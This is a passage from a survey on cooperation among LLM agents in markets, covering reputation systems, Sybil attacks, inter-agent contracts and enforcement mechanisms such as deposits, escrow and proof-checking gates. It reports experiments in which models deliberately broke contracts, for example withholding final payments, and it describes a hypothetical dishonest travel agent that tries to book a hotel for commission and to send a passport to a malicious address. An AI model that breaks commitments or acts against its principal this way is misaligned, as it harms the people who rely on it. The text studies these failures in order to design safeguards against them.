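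Two attackers that always defected and used false reports to praise each other and slander everyone else still earned less than the honest agents with most of the models, because agents compared the reports with their own experience. This defence is weaker in a market where each agent has little direct experience.

### Punishment and long memories

Experiments with other models support the idea that repeated dealings encourage cooperation, but show how easily this effect fails. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* found that a partner's reputation also affected cooperation, so the models it tested do respond to records. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) found that repetition did not systematically increase cooperation among four models across four games, but it measured their choices in the final round, where theory predicts the most defection.

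*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which sellers, like car mechanics, know better than customers what the customers need. Over 16 rounds, repeated dealings did little to keep sellers honest, because the LLM customers didn't punish dishonesty. When sellers were instructed to value total welfare, reputation reduced overcharging but increased the sale of unnecessary services. Designers can't assume that an agent will leave a bad seller just because it can see the seller's record.

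Other agents punish for too long. *The Memory Curse* tested seven open models in four dilemmas of up to 500 rounds. Each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another, and the models were told to aim for long-term rewards. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the prompt showed more past rounds. Gemma-3-12B kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but its cooperation rate in the trust game fell from 51.2 per cent with two past rounds visible to 9.5 per cent with 80. One defection led to retaliation, and both stayed in the prompt and led to further retaliation.

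The content of the history seems to matter more than its length. When the experimenters replaced the real history with an equally long record of invented cooperation, most of the cooperation returned. Invented records are no use in practice, but a designer can show agents only the last few rounds, or have software calculate each partner's standing from the full log and show it with a short reason. Tewolde and colleagues left this kind of built-in norm for future work.

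### Identities that last

A bad record does not deter an agent that can easily start again under a new name. Suppose a seller agent with a good record earns 10 credits a week and can, once, keep 60 credits of prepayments without delivering the orders. If it needs four weeks to win back customers under a new name, it loses 40 credits and gains 60, so it profits from cheating. If it needs ten weeks, it loses 100 and does better by staying honest. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this choice and points out that a better reputation also increases the temptation to cheat, because it attracts more money to steal. If the same agent held 150 credits of prepayments, it would profit from cheating even if it lost ten weeks of earnings.

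A participant that re-enters under a new account must therefore spend time regaining trust as well as pay the account fee. Making newcomers wait for trust protects the market but is unfair to the honest ones. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that this burden on newcomers is unavoidable when names are easy to replace. They also show that giving each participant one free name that it cannot replace avoids the problem.

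An operator can also mount a Sybil attack, running many identities at once and having them praise one another. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, is exposed to this because anyone can register in its public registries of agents' identities and reputations. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them, and that manipulation resembling Sybil attacks was widespread on all three blockchains it examined. It recommends accepting feedback only from verifiable transactions, grouping reviewers funded from the same source, and capping each group's influence.

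Counting principals is more practical than counting agents, which is unlikely to work. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that methods for proving that an account belongs to a unique human don't carry over to agents, which an operator can copy at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that agents are distinct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes at most one root credential per person, with every agent visibly tied to its principal. A reputation system can then disregard a hundred endorsements that trace back to one principal, and a principal can't escape its record by starting a new agent. But somebody has to verify the principals, who lose some privacy.

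When nobody can verify whom an agent acts for, ratings can be tailored to each buyer. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, rate a provider by the payment links between it and providers that the buyer already trusts. Fake accounts that pay only one another have no such links, so an attacker has to spend money to create them. Using 66 million payments by agents on 16 blockchains, they simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method based on similar customers' purchases. The payments averaged only about nine cents, however, so an attack could still cost little compared with the value of one large order. The method also does little for new buyers, because they have no trusted providers to start from.

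Agents also need to see the same record. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work by Christian Hilbe and colleagues showing that norms like Standing can become unstable when observers have private, incomplete or mistaken information. If C believes A is bad but D has never heard of A's defection, C's punishment of A looks to D like an unprovoked attack. A shared log of completed transactions prevents some of these disagreements, but agents can still disagree about whether a delivery was as good as promised.

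## Contracts between agents

Agents that sign a contract still choose their own actions, unlike agents that delegate their choices to a mediator, but the contract changes the payoffs of those actions. The simplest contract is a transfer that depends on the agents' actions, such as a payment from an agent that defects to one that cooperates.

### A payment that makes cooperation pay

Suppose A and B face the prisoner's dilemma from the first section and agree that any agent that defects will pay the other t. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

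| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **A defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

Suppose a contract requires an agent that defects alone to pay t to the agent that cooperated. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases if t is greater than 1. With a payment of 1.5, a lone defector gets 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. A payment of 0.8 is too small because a lone defector would still get 2.2.

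Both agents have reason to sign the contract, since each gets 2 with it and 1 without it. Once they sign, cooperation is the dominant strategy, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, whereas it remains one under repetition or mediation. This difference may help explain why contracts had the highest average score in Tewolde and colleagues' comparison. But the argument assumes that something outside the agents collects the payment.

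### Proposals that everyone must accept

The payment of 1.5 comes from Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, who extend the idea to games with many agents and many steps. They define a contract as a function θ that gives each agent i a transfer θ_i(s, a), depending on the state of the game s and everyone's actions a. The transfers always add up to zero, so the contract moves payoffs between agents without creating any. It can also include a fee that agents pay each other on signing. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, agent i's reward at each step becomes

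R_i(s, a) + θ_i(s, a).

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if every agent can observe the whole state and the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total payoff. Suppose A proposes a contract in the prisoner's dilemma. B gets 1 without a contract, so it will reject anything that leaves it with less. The highest possible total is 4, so A can get at most 3. To get 3, A proposes a contract that makes defection unprofitable and charges B a signing fee of 1. Both then cooperate, leaving A with 3 and B with 1. A contract with a lower total would leave A with less, so A has no reason to propose one.

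The same proof shows that the proposer can take the entire gain, as in a single-round bargaining game. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers if fairness matters, though this may reduce the total payoff. Letting several agents propose contracts instead would break the guarantee. An agent could then steer the game towards a position where it does well without a contract, so that the next proposer has to offer it more.

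The guarantee also requires large penalties. The proof uses a fine equal to the most an agent could earn in the whole game, which a principal with a small balance may be unable to pay. Whoever applies the contract must also be able to tell which agent deviated.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on small neural networks that learned by trial and error, not on language models. In one game, agents ate apples that grew only if somebody cleaned a nearby river. Cleaning earned nothing, so selfish agents left it to others. A contract that rewarded agents for each piece of waste they removed solved this problem. Voluntary gifts did not, because an agent that has already benefited from the cleaning gains nothing by rewarding the cleaner. In the harder games, ordinary training with contracts was often not enough, and agents did well only after practising under randomly chosen contracts.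 The researchers also designed the contracts themselves, so the agents chose only a single number, such as the reward per piece of waste. Language models can write their own terms, so they can go wrong in many more ways.

### Promises made separately

The requirement that both agents sign is important. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that binding promises of payments, published by each agent without the other's consent, need not produce cooperation, even if the agents know everything about the game and can make promises for free. This is because an agent can use a promise to commit itself to defecting as well as to reward its partner.

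To see how, raise the payoff of a lone defector from 3 to 3.5 and leave the others unchanged. If each agent promises to pay its partner 1.6 for cooperating, both cooperate, the payments cancel out, and each gets 2. But A can do better with two different promises:

- A will pay B 1.6 whenever A itself cooperates.
- A will pay B 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects.

The first promise cancels the reward B has offered, so A now prefers to defect. B would then get 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. A ends up with 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4, while their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3.5.

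A can get almost 2.5, whatever B promises, by reducing the second payment towards 1, and B can do the same. Mutual cooperation yields only 4 in total, so they can't both get 2.5, and at least one agent will want to change its promise. With the original payoff of 3, this strategy earns slightly less than 2 and isn't worthwhile. A joint contract avoids the problem because neither agent can change its half alone.

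### Hold-up and incomplete contracts

Many deals require one side to spend money before the other has to do anything. Suppose agent B can spend 6 credits to prepare a dataset that is worth 10 to agent A and nothing to anyone else. If they bargain over the price only after the work is finished, B has already spent its 6 credits and has no other buyer. An even split of the 10 gives B 5, so it loses 1. B can foresee this, so it refuses to start, and the agents miss a joint gain of 4. This is the hold-up problem, in which an agent avoids a worthwhile investment because its partner could exploit it afterwards.

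An enforceable contract at a price of 8 solves the problem, since each agent gains 2. Payment in advance only shifts the risk to A, because B could keep the money and deliver nothing. Paying in instalments reduces what either agent can lose at any one time, but the agent who has to act last can still default.

A contract can also be incomplete, meaning that it doesn't say what should happen in some situations. Suppose the source data changes format halfway through the job, raising B's total cost from 6 to 9. At a price of 8, B would lose money, so it may threaten to stop unless A pays more. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of incompleteness. The terms may allow several courses of action without choosing between them, or they may turn out to be impossible to meet.

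A contingency clause settles in advance what happens if a certain event occurs, such as a price of 9.5 if the format changes. ContractSim, the test that Sajja and colleagues built, covers four types of clause for a supplier that cannot deliver everything it promised:

- Substitution lets the supplier deliver other products of equal value.
- Payment deduction lets the customer subtract the value of the missing goods from its next payment.
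- Rollover gives the supplier until the next delivery to make up the shortfall.
- A grim trigger ends the dealings after a violation.

### Negotiating a catering contract

In ContractSim's main scenario, a customer with a budget of $200 orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The contract runs for 11 weeks, with six payments alternating with five deliveries. The agents negotiate in free text for up to 50 rounds and must agree on every price, quantity and payment. Only the caterer knows how ingredient prices vary and how much stock it is likely to lose. If the talks fail, the customer buys elsewhere at prices that leave it no gain, and the caterer makes no profit.

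Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with high reasoning. The prompts told customers to maximise expected utility, meaning their unspent budget plus the value of the food, and suppliers to maximise expected profit. Every pairing of models negotiated three times in each of six environments. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15 per cent of the contracts were not mutually beneficial. Sajja and colleagues determined this by converting each contract into formal constraints and calculating what each side could expect if each complied for as long as the other did.

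Uncertainty caused most of the problems. In the four environments with little or no randomness, every pairing of models achieved mutual benefit on average. In the two with high randomness, seven of nine pairings did so when the customer valued the food highly, and three of nine when it did not.

The last environment was so difficult because, by a rough calculation, guaranteeing a dish cost at least as much as the dish was worth to the customer. The supplier might receive only half of what it ordered, so to be certain of making one pizza, it had to order ingredients for two. These cost $12 on average, and the pizza was worth $12. Guaranteeing a portion of pasta cost $7 for a value of $6, and soup cost $5 for a value of $3. Leftovers reduced these costs somewhat, but a contract that promised fixed quantities with certainty could hardly benefit both sides. They had to accept some risk or agree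 on what would happen after a shortfall.

The models did not add contingency clauses on their own. When the prompt suggested such clauses, the models included more of them, but the contracts were barely more complete or more likely to be fulfilled. Since telling agents to consider contingencies is not enough, a designer could supply tested clauses and have software calculate their effect before the agent signs.

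Sajja and colleagues also report that a simple concession rule did better than the models. Each side starts with an ambitious target and lowers it towards its outside option as the deadline approaches. Its target at time t is

lowest + (highest − lowest) × (1 − (t / deadline)^(1/5)),

so it gives up about 63 per cent of the range in the first tenth of the time available. It accepts any offer that meets its target. Otherwise, it makes random changes to the other side's last offer and proposes a version that it values just above the target. The rule used only each side's own information and rough estimates of costs, yet it found mutually beneficial contracts even under high uncertainty.

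However, the comparison favours the rule, because Sajja and colleagues ran the rule many times with different outside options and kept only the best reliable contracts, while each result for the models is an average of three negotiations. The experiment therefore shows that better contracts were possible, but not how much better a single run of the rule would do. The models often passed over a better offer before accepting a worse one, so they could have improved their results without any new proposals.

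### Performing the contract

In a second stage, Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts to carry out, so that bad bargaining would not affect the results. The other party was a program. The most informative program was a conditional complier, which keeps to the contract until the other side breaks it and then stops dealing. The table shows average results against this program, with a second copy of the program included for comparison. The customer's payoff combines its unspent budget with the value of the food it received.

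| Player | Payoff as customer ($) | Profit as supplier ($) | Broke the contract first as supplier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 347.1 | 53.9 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 355.8 | 40.7 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 366.1 | 54.7 | 28.9 |
| Conditional complier | 343.8 | 49.0 | 2.8 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 per cent of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. It met its obligations on 83 per cent of turns before any breach by the supplier. The timing made sense for a selfish player, because a customer that stops paying in week 3 loses its later deliveries, whereas by week 11 the supplier has nothing left to withhold.

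In the environments with randomness, the models broke contracts about as often when a competent supplier could fulfil them 95 per cent of the time as when it could fulfil them 55 per cent of the time, so difficult terms do not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, assisted by a language model, classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 per cent of suppliers'. One Claude Opus 5 supplier deliberately stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

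The prompt instructed each customer to perform the contract in the way that maximised its private utility, and the only penalty for a breach was that the program refused to continue. Withholding the last payment therefore followed from the instructions, as defection did in the one-shot games, although Sajja and colleagues describe the models as putting narrow self-interest above commitment.

The models were better at limiting their own losses. GPT-5.6 Sol immediately stopped supplying a program that never paid, and lost nothing. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost an average of $11.40 and Claude Opus 5 lost $19.60 before they stopped supplying it.

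### Prompts against breaking the contract

Sajja and colleagues then added instructions to the performance prompt. In one, they told the agent to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it committed a violation. These instructions reduced the breach rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. Advice to plan for several possible outcomes had no significant effect.

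Compliance also lowered the agents' payoffs. With both instructions, customers' utility fell towards that of the conditional complier, which suggests that most of their earlier advantage came from breaking contracts. Suppliers receive the payments that customers no longer withhold, so the system as a whole does not lose from this change. Suppliers' profit, however, fell well below the program's. They may have bought too many ingredients to avoid a shortfall, though the payoffs alone are not enough to confirm this.

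A principal that cares only about its own payoff therefore has reason to leave these instructions out. Its partner can't see the prompt, so it needs another reason to expect payment. Also, despite the warning about repetition, no later contract depended on the agent's behaviour.

Real repetition might work well, though. Let T be the payoff from breaking a contract, R the payoff when both comply, and P the payoff when neither side does anything. Sajja and colleagues prove that compliance can be an equilibrium if agents value the next contract at a fraction δ of the current one, where

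δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

for both sides, and both can see every violation. GPT-5.6 Sol's average of $366 as a customer can serve as a rough value for T and the program's $344 for R. A customer that doesn't trade keeps its $200, so the threshold is 22 / 166, or about 0.13. Even a 13 per cent chance of another such contract would make the average breach unprofitable, if the supplier never dealt with that customer again. Contracts with an unusually large final payment would need a higher chance.

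Without future dealings, the designer can make the last payment smaller or take it out of the customer's hands, for example with escrow.

### Code or plain language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of writing down a contract. In its test, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour, but the red player starts with no blue chips and the blue player with no red ones. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip it has left, or nothing if it doesn't reach the goal. The agents were prompted to pursue their own scores.

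In the main version, players promise to use their chips for a partner's later moves instead of swapping chips directly, and they can break the promise when the time comes. Without contracts, the models failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises on average, from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B. The risk is greatest near the end of the game. If one player controls both squares next to the goal, its partner needs help at a point when the first player may no longer need anything in return.

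Before the game, the players could negotiate a contract over which squares each would pay for. Software enforced both kinds of contract by transferring chips automatically. In the code version, a judge model turned the agreement into a list of squares, payers and colours, which both players had to approve. In the plain-language version, the judge kept the whole conversation and decided at each move whether the agreement covered it, and the software transferred a chip only if it did.

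On 20 boards, each player needed exactly two chips from the other. Both players reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with code contracts, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with plain-language contracts. The gap between code and plain-language contracts is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that plain-language contracts are worse than none, because most models played each board only once under each condition.

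Mistakes by the judge do not seem to explain the gap, since only 3 of the 1,155 moves it approved were errors. The terms weren't less generous either. Under both kinds of contract, players used the agreement to cover about 2.6 of the 4 squares they needed per game. They had to make further deals during the game to cover the rest, and the two conditions differed in those deals.

| Per game on these boards | Code | Plain language |
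|---|---|---|
| Further deals proposed | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Further deals accepted | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Wyse and colleagues attribute the difference to over-anchoring, in which the models relied too heavily on their existing agreement. When a model declined a further deal, it cited the contract as a justification in its reasoning 94 per cent of the time if the contract was in plain language and 74 per cent if it was in code. The contracts were insufficient, so these refusals often left a player stranded.

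This account fits the numbers, but it doesn't explain why plain language should have a stronger effect. One plausible reason is that a list makes omissions easier to see. An agent that needs two squares can see that the list includes only one, whereas after a friendly conversation it may assume that the agreement covers its whole route. Both players also had to approve the list, which gave them another chance to notice a misunderstanding. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving agents a list of the agreed squares while leaving enforcement to the judge.

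Large differences between models are also lost in the average. The next table shows how often both players finished across all 80 boards, including some where one or both could reach the goal alone.

| Model | No contract (%) | Code (%) | Plain language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 94 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 86 | 65 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71 | 69 | 65 |
| Qwen3-235B | 44 | 80 | 65 |
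| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 76 | 55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 26 | 68 | 29 |

Code contracts mainly helped the models that did badly without them. Plain-language contracts helped Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1 but seriously hurt the performance of Llama 4 Maverick, which had almost always succeeded through ordinary deals. All six models are older than those in ContractSim, and each played only against a copy of itself, so the results may not carry over to newer models or pairs of different models.

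When players could exchange chips immediately, they needed a contract much less. On the boards where each needed the other, they earned 93 per cent of the maximum joint score without a contract and 64 per cent with a plain-language one. If a designer can have both sides hand over what they owe at the same time, that may be simpler than a contract.

### Unequal terms

CT-Bench's third kind of contract transferred points instead of chips. A player could promise to give its partner up to 20 of its own points after reaching the goal. This gave the partner a reason to help the player reach the goal, even if the player had nothing else to offer.

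On 40 boards, only one player could reach the goal alone, which gave that player an outside option. The points contracts on these boards were often very unequal. Only one player was to receive any points in 39 per cent of cases, and in 74 per cent for the two Qwen models. Code contracts over squares were more balanced, with each player paying for the same number of squares in 49 per cent of cases. Points may make unequal terms easier to write, because an agent can ask for any number of points without working out a new route.

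The stronger player's advantage grew when GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's position and chips. It secured a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when this information was hidden. Moving first also seems to have helped. The red player, which always opened the negotiation, obtained about 60 per cent of the promised points even on boards that gave it no advantage. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theory, the proposer gets the whole gain, but here the other player could make counteroffers.

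A contract with unequal terms can still benefit both players if each does better than it would alone, but that rarely happened on these boards. Both players beat their solo scores in 10 per cent of games with points contracts, 9 per cent with plain-language contracts, 6 per cent with code contracts and none without a contract. Code contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. An agent in the stronger position that understood this would have little reason to sign unless the weaker one offered it more.

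### Precision and unforeseen cases

A contract written in code is precise, but it covers only the cases its writers thought to include. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that such contracts may do worse in volatile settings where nobody can foresee every outcome. Their test could not show this weakness, because the board never changed and the players could see all of it. For the same reason, it could not show the main advantage of plain-language contracts, which is that a judge can apply a general term to a case nobody had considered.

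A contract written as code can cover many cases with one formula. In ContractSim's uncertain environments, three ingredients can each have one of two prices every week, which makes 8 combinations a week and 32,768 over five weeks. A formula such as the cost of ingredients plus 20 per cent covers them all, but it handles only changes in price. If a cheese supplier goes out of business, the formula doesn't help, while a term that allows "a comparable ingredient" might.

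With a plain-language term of this kind, someone must later decide what counts as comparable, and by then each side knows which answer it would prefer. If one side has already spent money it cannot recover, the hold-up problem returns.

A sensible contract between LLM agents puts prices, quantities, dates and foreseeable shortfalls in code and covers everything else in a plain-language clause. That clause should specify who will interpret it and what happens to goods and money during a dispute. Both agents should also receive a list of what the code covers and omits, so that neither assumes it covers the whole agreement.

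## Enforcing commitments

A contract changes what agents do only if something makes them keep it. Prevention makes a breach impossible, for instance by never giving the agent control of the money it promised to pay. This works on any agent that can't get around the software. Deterrence leaves a breach possible but makes the agent lose more than it gains. It works only if someone notices the breach and the agent responds to incentives, which GPT-4o didn't always do when it could delegate to a mediator.

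### Deposits

Suppose an agent gains g by breaking a contract, and the breach comes to light with probability q. Before work starts, the agent's principal lodges a deposit D with a third party. It forfeits the deposit if the breach comes to light and otherwise gets it back. Breaking the contract then yields an average of g − qD, so it doesn't pay if

D ≥ g / q.

If an agent would gain 40 credits by breaking a commitment and has an 80 per cent chance of being caught, a deposit of 40 / 0.8 = 50 credits cancels the expected gain. A deposit of 40 is too small, because the agent would lose 32 credits on average and still come out 8 ahead. If the chance of detection is only 5 per cent, the deposit has to be 800 credits, and few principals would lock up that much money for a small job.

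The rule assumes that the agent keeps its gain even after detection. If the third party can also take the gain back, a breach yields (1 − q)g − qD, and a deposit of 10 is enough. The rule also assumes one deposit per contract. An agent that deposits 50 credits once and signs ten such contracts can break all ten, gain 400 credits and lose only 50.

The designer also has to decide who receives a forfeited deposit. If it goes to the other party, that party has a reason to allege breaches that never happened, but if it goes to anyone else, the victim gets no compensation.

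In Sajja and colleagues' catering test, a missing payment was obvious, so q was close to 1. A deposit of about $22 would have cancelled GPT-5.6 Sol's average gain from breaking contracts as a customer. Contracts with a large final payment would need a larger deposit, unless the agents had future business to lose.

### Escrow and all-or-nothing exchange

Escrow can prevent the same breach. The customer deposits the last payment with a third party before the last delivery, so it can no longer withhold the money. But someone has to tell the third party that the food has arrived. If only the customer can confirm delivery, it can withhold the confirmation instead, and if the caterer's word is enough, the caterer can collect without delivering. A common compromise is to release the money after a few days unless the customer objects, but then someone has to judge the objections.

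When both sides owe something that software can transfer, they can swap without relying on anyone's word. Suppose agent A is buying 60 GPU-hours from agent B for 100 credits, and the credits and the GPU-hours are on separate ledgers. Databases have long used a method called two-phase commit for such cases:

1. A coordinating program asks both ledgers to prepare. Each checks that the asset is there, locks it and answers yes, or else answers no.
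2. If both answer yes, the coordinator records the decision to go ahead and tells both to make the transfer. If either answers no or stays silent too long, it tells both to cancel and unlock.

Neither agent can end up with both assets. But if the coordinator crashes after a ledger has answered yes, that ledger can't safely unlock its asset, because the other ledger may already have made its transfer. Both assets may then stay locked until the coordinator recovers. The method also works only if each ledger acts on its answer. An agent that held its own asset could answer yes, receive the payment and keep the asset, so something other than the agents has to hold the assets.

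All-or-nothing exchange doesn't suit work that takes a week, because the work isn't handed over at a single moment. It also suits information poorly, because a buyer that inspects a dataset before paying may already have what it wanted.

### A proof with every action

A gate is a program that checks every action before it runs. The price check on a shop's sales, described in the section on bargaining, is a simple gate with a fixed rule. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a more general gate called the Airlock. The agent must send each tool call with a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the contract. The Airlock runs the call only if a small program accepts the proof. The agent does most of the work, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but nobody has to trust the agent because the program checks its proof.

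In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent. Both sides first sign a contract with three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- Bookings may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel booked must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

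No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties also appoint a specific model with a specific prompt as an expert to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock then takes the passport and a 300-euro fee into escrow. Its software is open, and both parties verify that the running copy is the one they agreed on.

For each call, the Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove. Let s be the current state of the records, i the details of the call and C the clauses. A model of the tool, D, lists every state s′ that the call might lead to, including states partway through. The core of the statement is

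for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′).

The agent must prove this for every state consistent with what it can see, and for any changes the Airlock's model allows before the call runs. Suppose bookings so far come to 900 euros. A booking capped at 1,100 euros can bring the total to at most 2,000, so a proof exists if the hotel's rating is also high enough. With a cap of 1,200 euros, the total could reach 2,100, so the statement is false and no proof can pass. The model must also allow at least one outcome of the call, because otherwise the statement would be trivially true for a call the model doesn't cover.

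The table follows the agency's agent, which in this example is dishonest, through a shortened version of the job.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency commission | Rejected | The hotel has no recorded rating |
| Rate Belvedere | 5 | The expert's judgement |
| Rate Belvedere again | 5 | The same evidence returns the recorded rating |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | 8 | The expert's judgement |
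| Book Aurora for 900 euros | Accepted | The rating and the total are within the limits |
| Send the passport to an address from a malicious email | Rejected | The address is not the consulate's |
| Collect the fee | Rejected | The visa is still pending |
| Collect the fee after the visa arrives | 300 euros released | The agent can prove that it has met the goal |

The family doesn't have to approve the final payment, so they can't withhold the money. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the 300 euros. The refund doesn't cover hotels already paid for from the separate travel budget, so the family could still lose money.

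None of the three clauses really needs a proof, because ordinary code could add up the bookings, compare the address with a list and look up the rating. Proofs become useful when a rule is too complicated for a program to decide on the spot, or when the parties want to let the agent take any safe action without listing every one in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues leave open whether agents can find such proofs quickly and cheaply enough.

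### What the parties still have to trust

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, the clauses hold even if the agent is malicious. The table shows how the travel contract could go wrong if one of these conditions failed.

| Condition | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A false claim about the budget passes |
| The tool models include everything a call can do | A hotel charges a fee that the model leaves out |
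| The records match the world | A room appears as reserved after the hotel has cancelled it |
| The clauses express what the parties want | The hotel's dates don't match the flights |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | A second connection lets it make bookings that nobody counts |
| The expert judges well | A flattering description earns a poor hotel an 8 |

Only some of these conditions are mathematical. Whether a hotel can add a fee depends on its booking system, and someone has to check this and take responsibility for the answer. Isolation also takes some care, because if the agent's model runs on an outside provider's servers, the provider sees whatever the agent sends it. The paper's subtitle describes commitments that AI agents "cannot break", which is true only while all the conditions hold.

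The Airlock also can't make the agent do the work. An agent that does nothing for 30 days breaks none of the three clauses, and the family gets its fee back but no trip. Prevention therefore suits forbidden actions better than promised ones. For promised work, a designer can withhold payment until the agent finishes, and add a deposit if failure would cost the customer more than the fee. Ciliberto and colleagues mention deposits and insurance but leave the design of both for later work.

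The paper covers one agent under one contract. If two agents drew on the same budget under separate contracts, a proof that one stays within the budget would have to allow for whatever the other spends in the meantime. Ciliberto and colleagues leave shared resources and subcontracts to a second paper.

### Contracts for budgets

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) deals with a simpler problem: stopping agents from using too many resources. It begins with a report of two agents that kept asking each other questions in a loop for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contract specifies the inputs, the required output, the tools the agent may use, a resource budget, a time limit, success criteria and conditions for stopping. An agent can pass parts of its budget to other agents, but the total can't exceed what it has.

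The software counts tokens after each model call and stops the agent once it has used up its budget. It can't stop a call that is already running, because the final count arrives only when the call ends. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. A designer who needs a strict limit should also cap the length of each response and stop the agent while the budget still covers one more call.

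Ye and Tan tested the contracts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a contract, the agents had 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and the prompt showed how much they had left. Without one, they had six rounds and no token limit. Contracts cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461.

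The token limit probably contributed little to this, because agents with contracts used on average only 7 per cent of the tokens it allowed. The lower number of rounds and the prompts are more likely causes, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Agents with contracts solved 37 of the 70 problems, and those without solved 42. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a test with so few problems could easily miss a real loss of several percentage points.

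A contract counts as fulfilled when the total weight of the conditions the agent has met reaches a threshold. Suppose finishing the code has a weight of 0.5, documenting it 0.3 and passing the tests 0.2, with a threshold of 0.8. The agent can then fulfil the contract with code that fails every test. Essential conditions should be required separately, so that meeting other conditions can't make up for failing them.

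These contracts mostly let an owner control its own agents. Unlike escrow or the Airlock, they don't hold one principal to a promise made to another.

### Commitment through disclosed code

An agent can also commit itself by showing the other side the program that will decide its action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the first section, each player gets 2. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The players can therefore cooperate in a single round, without future dealings or anyone to collect a penalty.

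Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

The method is fragile because the programs must match character for character. If one player adds a space, both programs defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. It finds this out by running the other program, which may run it in turn. The chain ends when one of them cooperates outright. At a probability of 5 per cent, the chain has 20 links on average, which would be expensive if each link were a call to a language model. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that Oesterheld's program doesn't generally work with three or more players,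 and proposes a version meant to be more general.

A third kind of program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Despite the apparent circularity, two such programs do cooperate if they can search for proofs that are long enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extended this theory to programs with only partial information about each other. In simulations with simple programs, not language models, more information led to more cooperation.

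Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can use disclosed code. They first showed the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name. Even at 88 per cent, an agent that relied on these predictions would misjudge about one program in eight, and none of the programs was written to mislead a language model.

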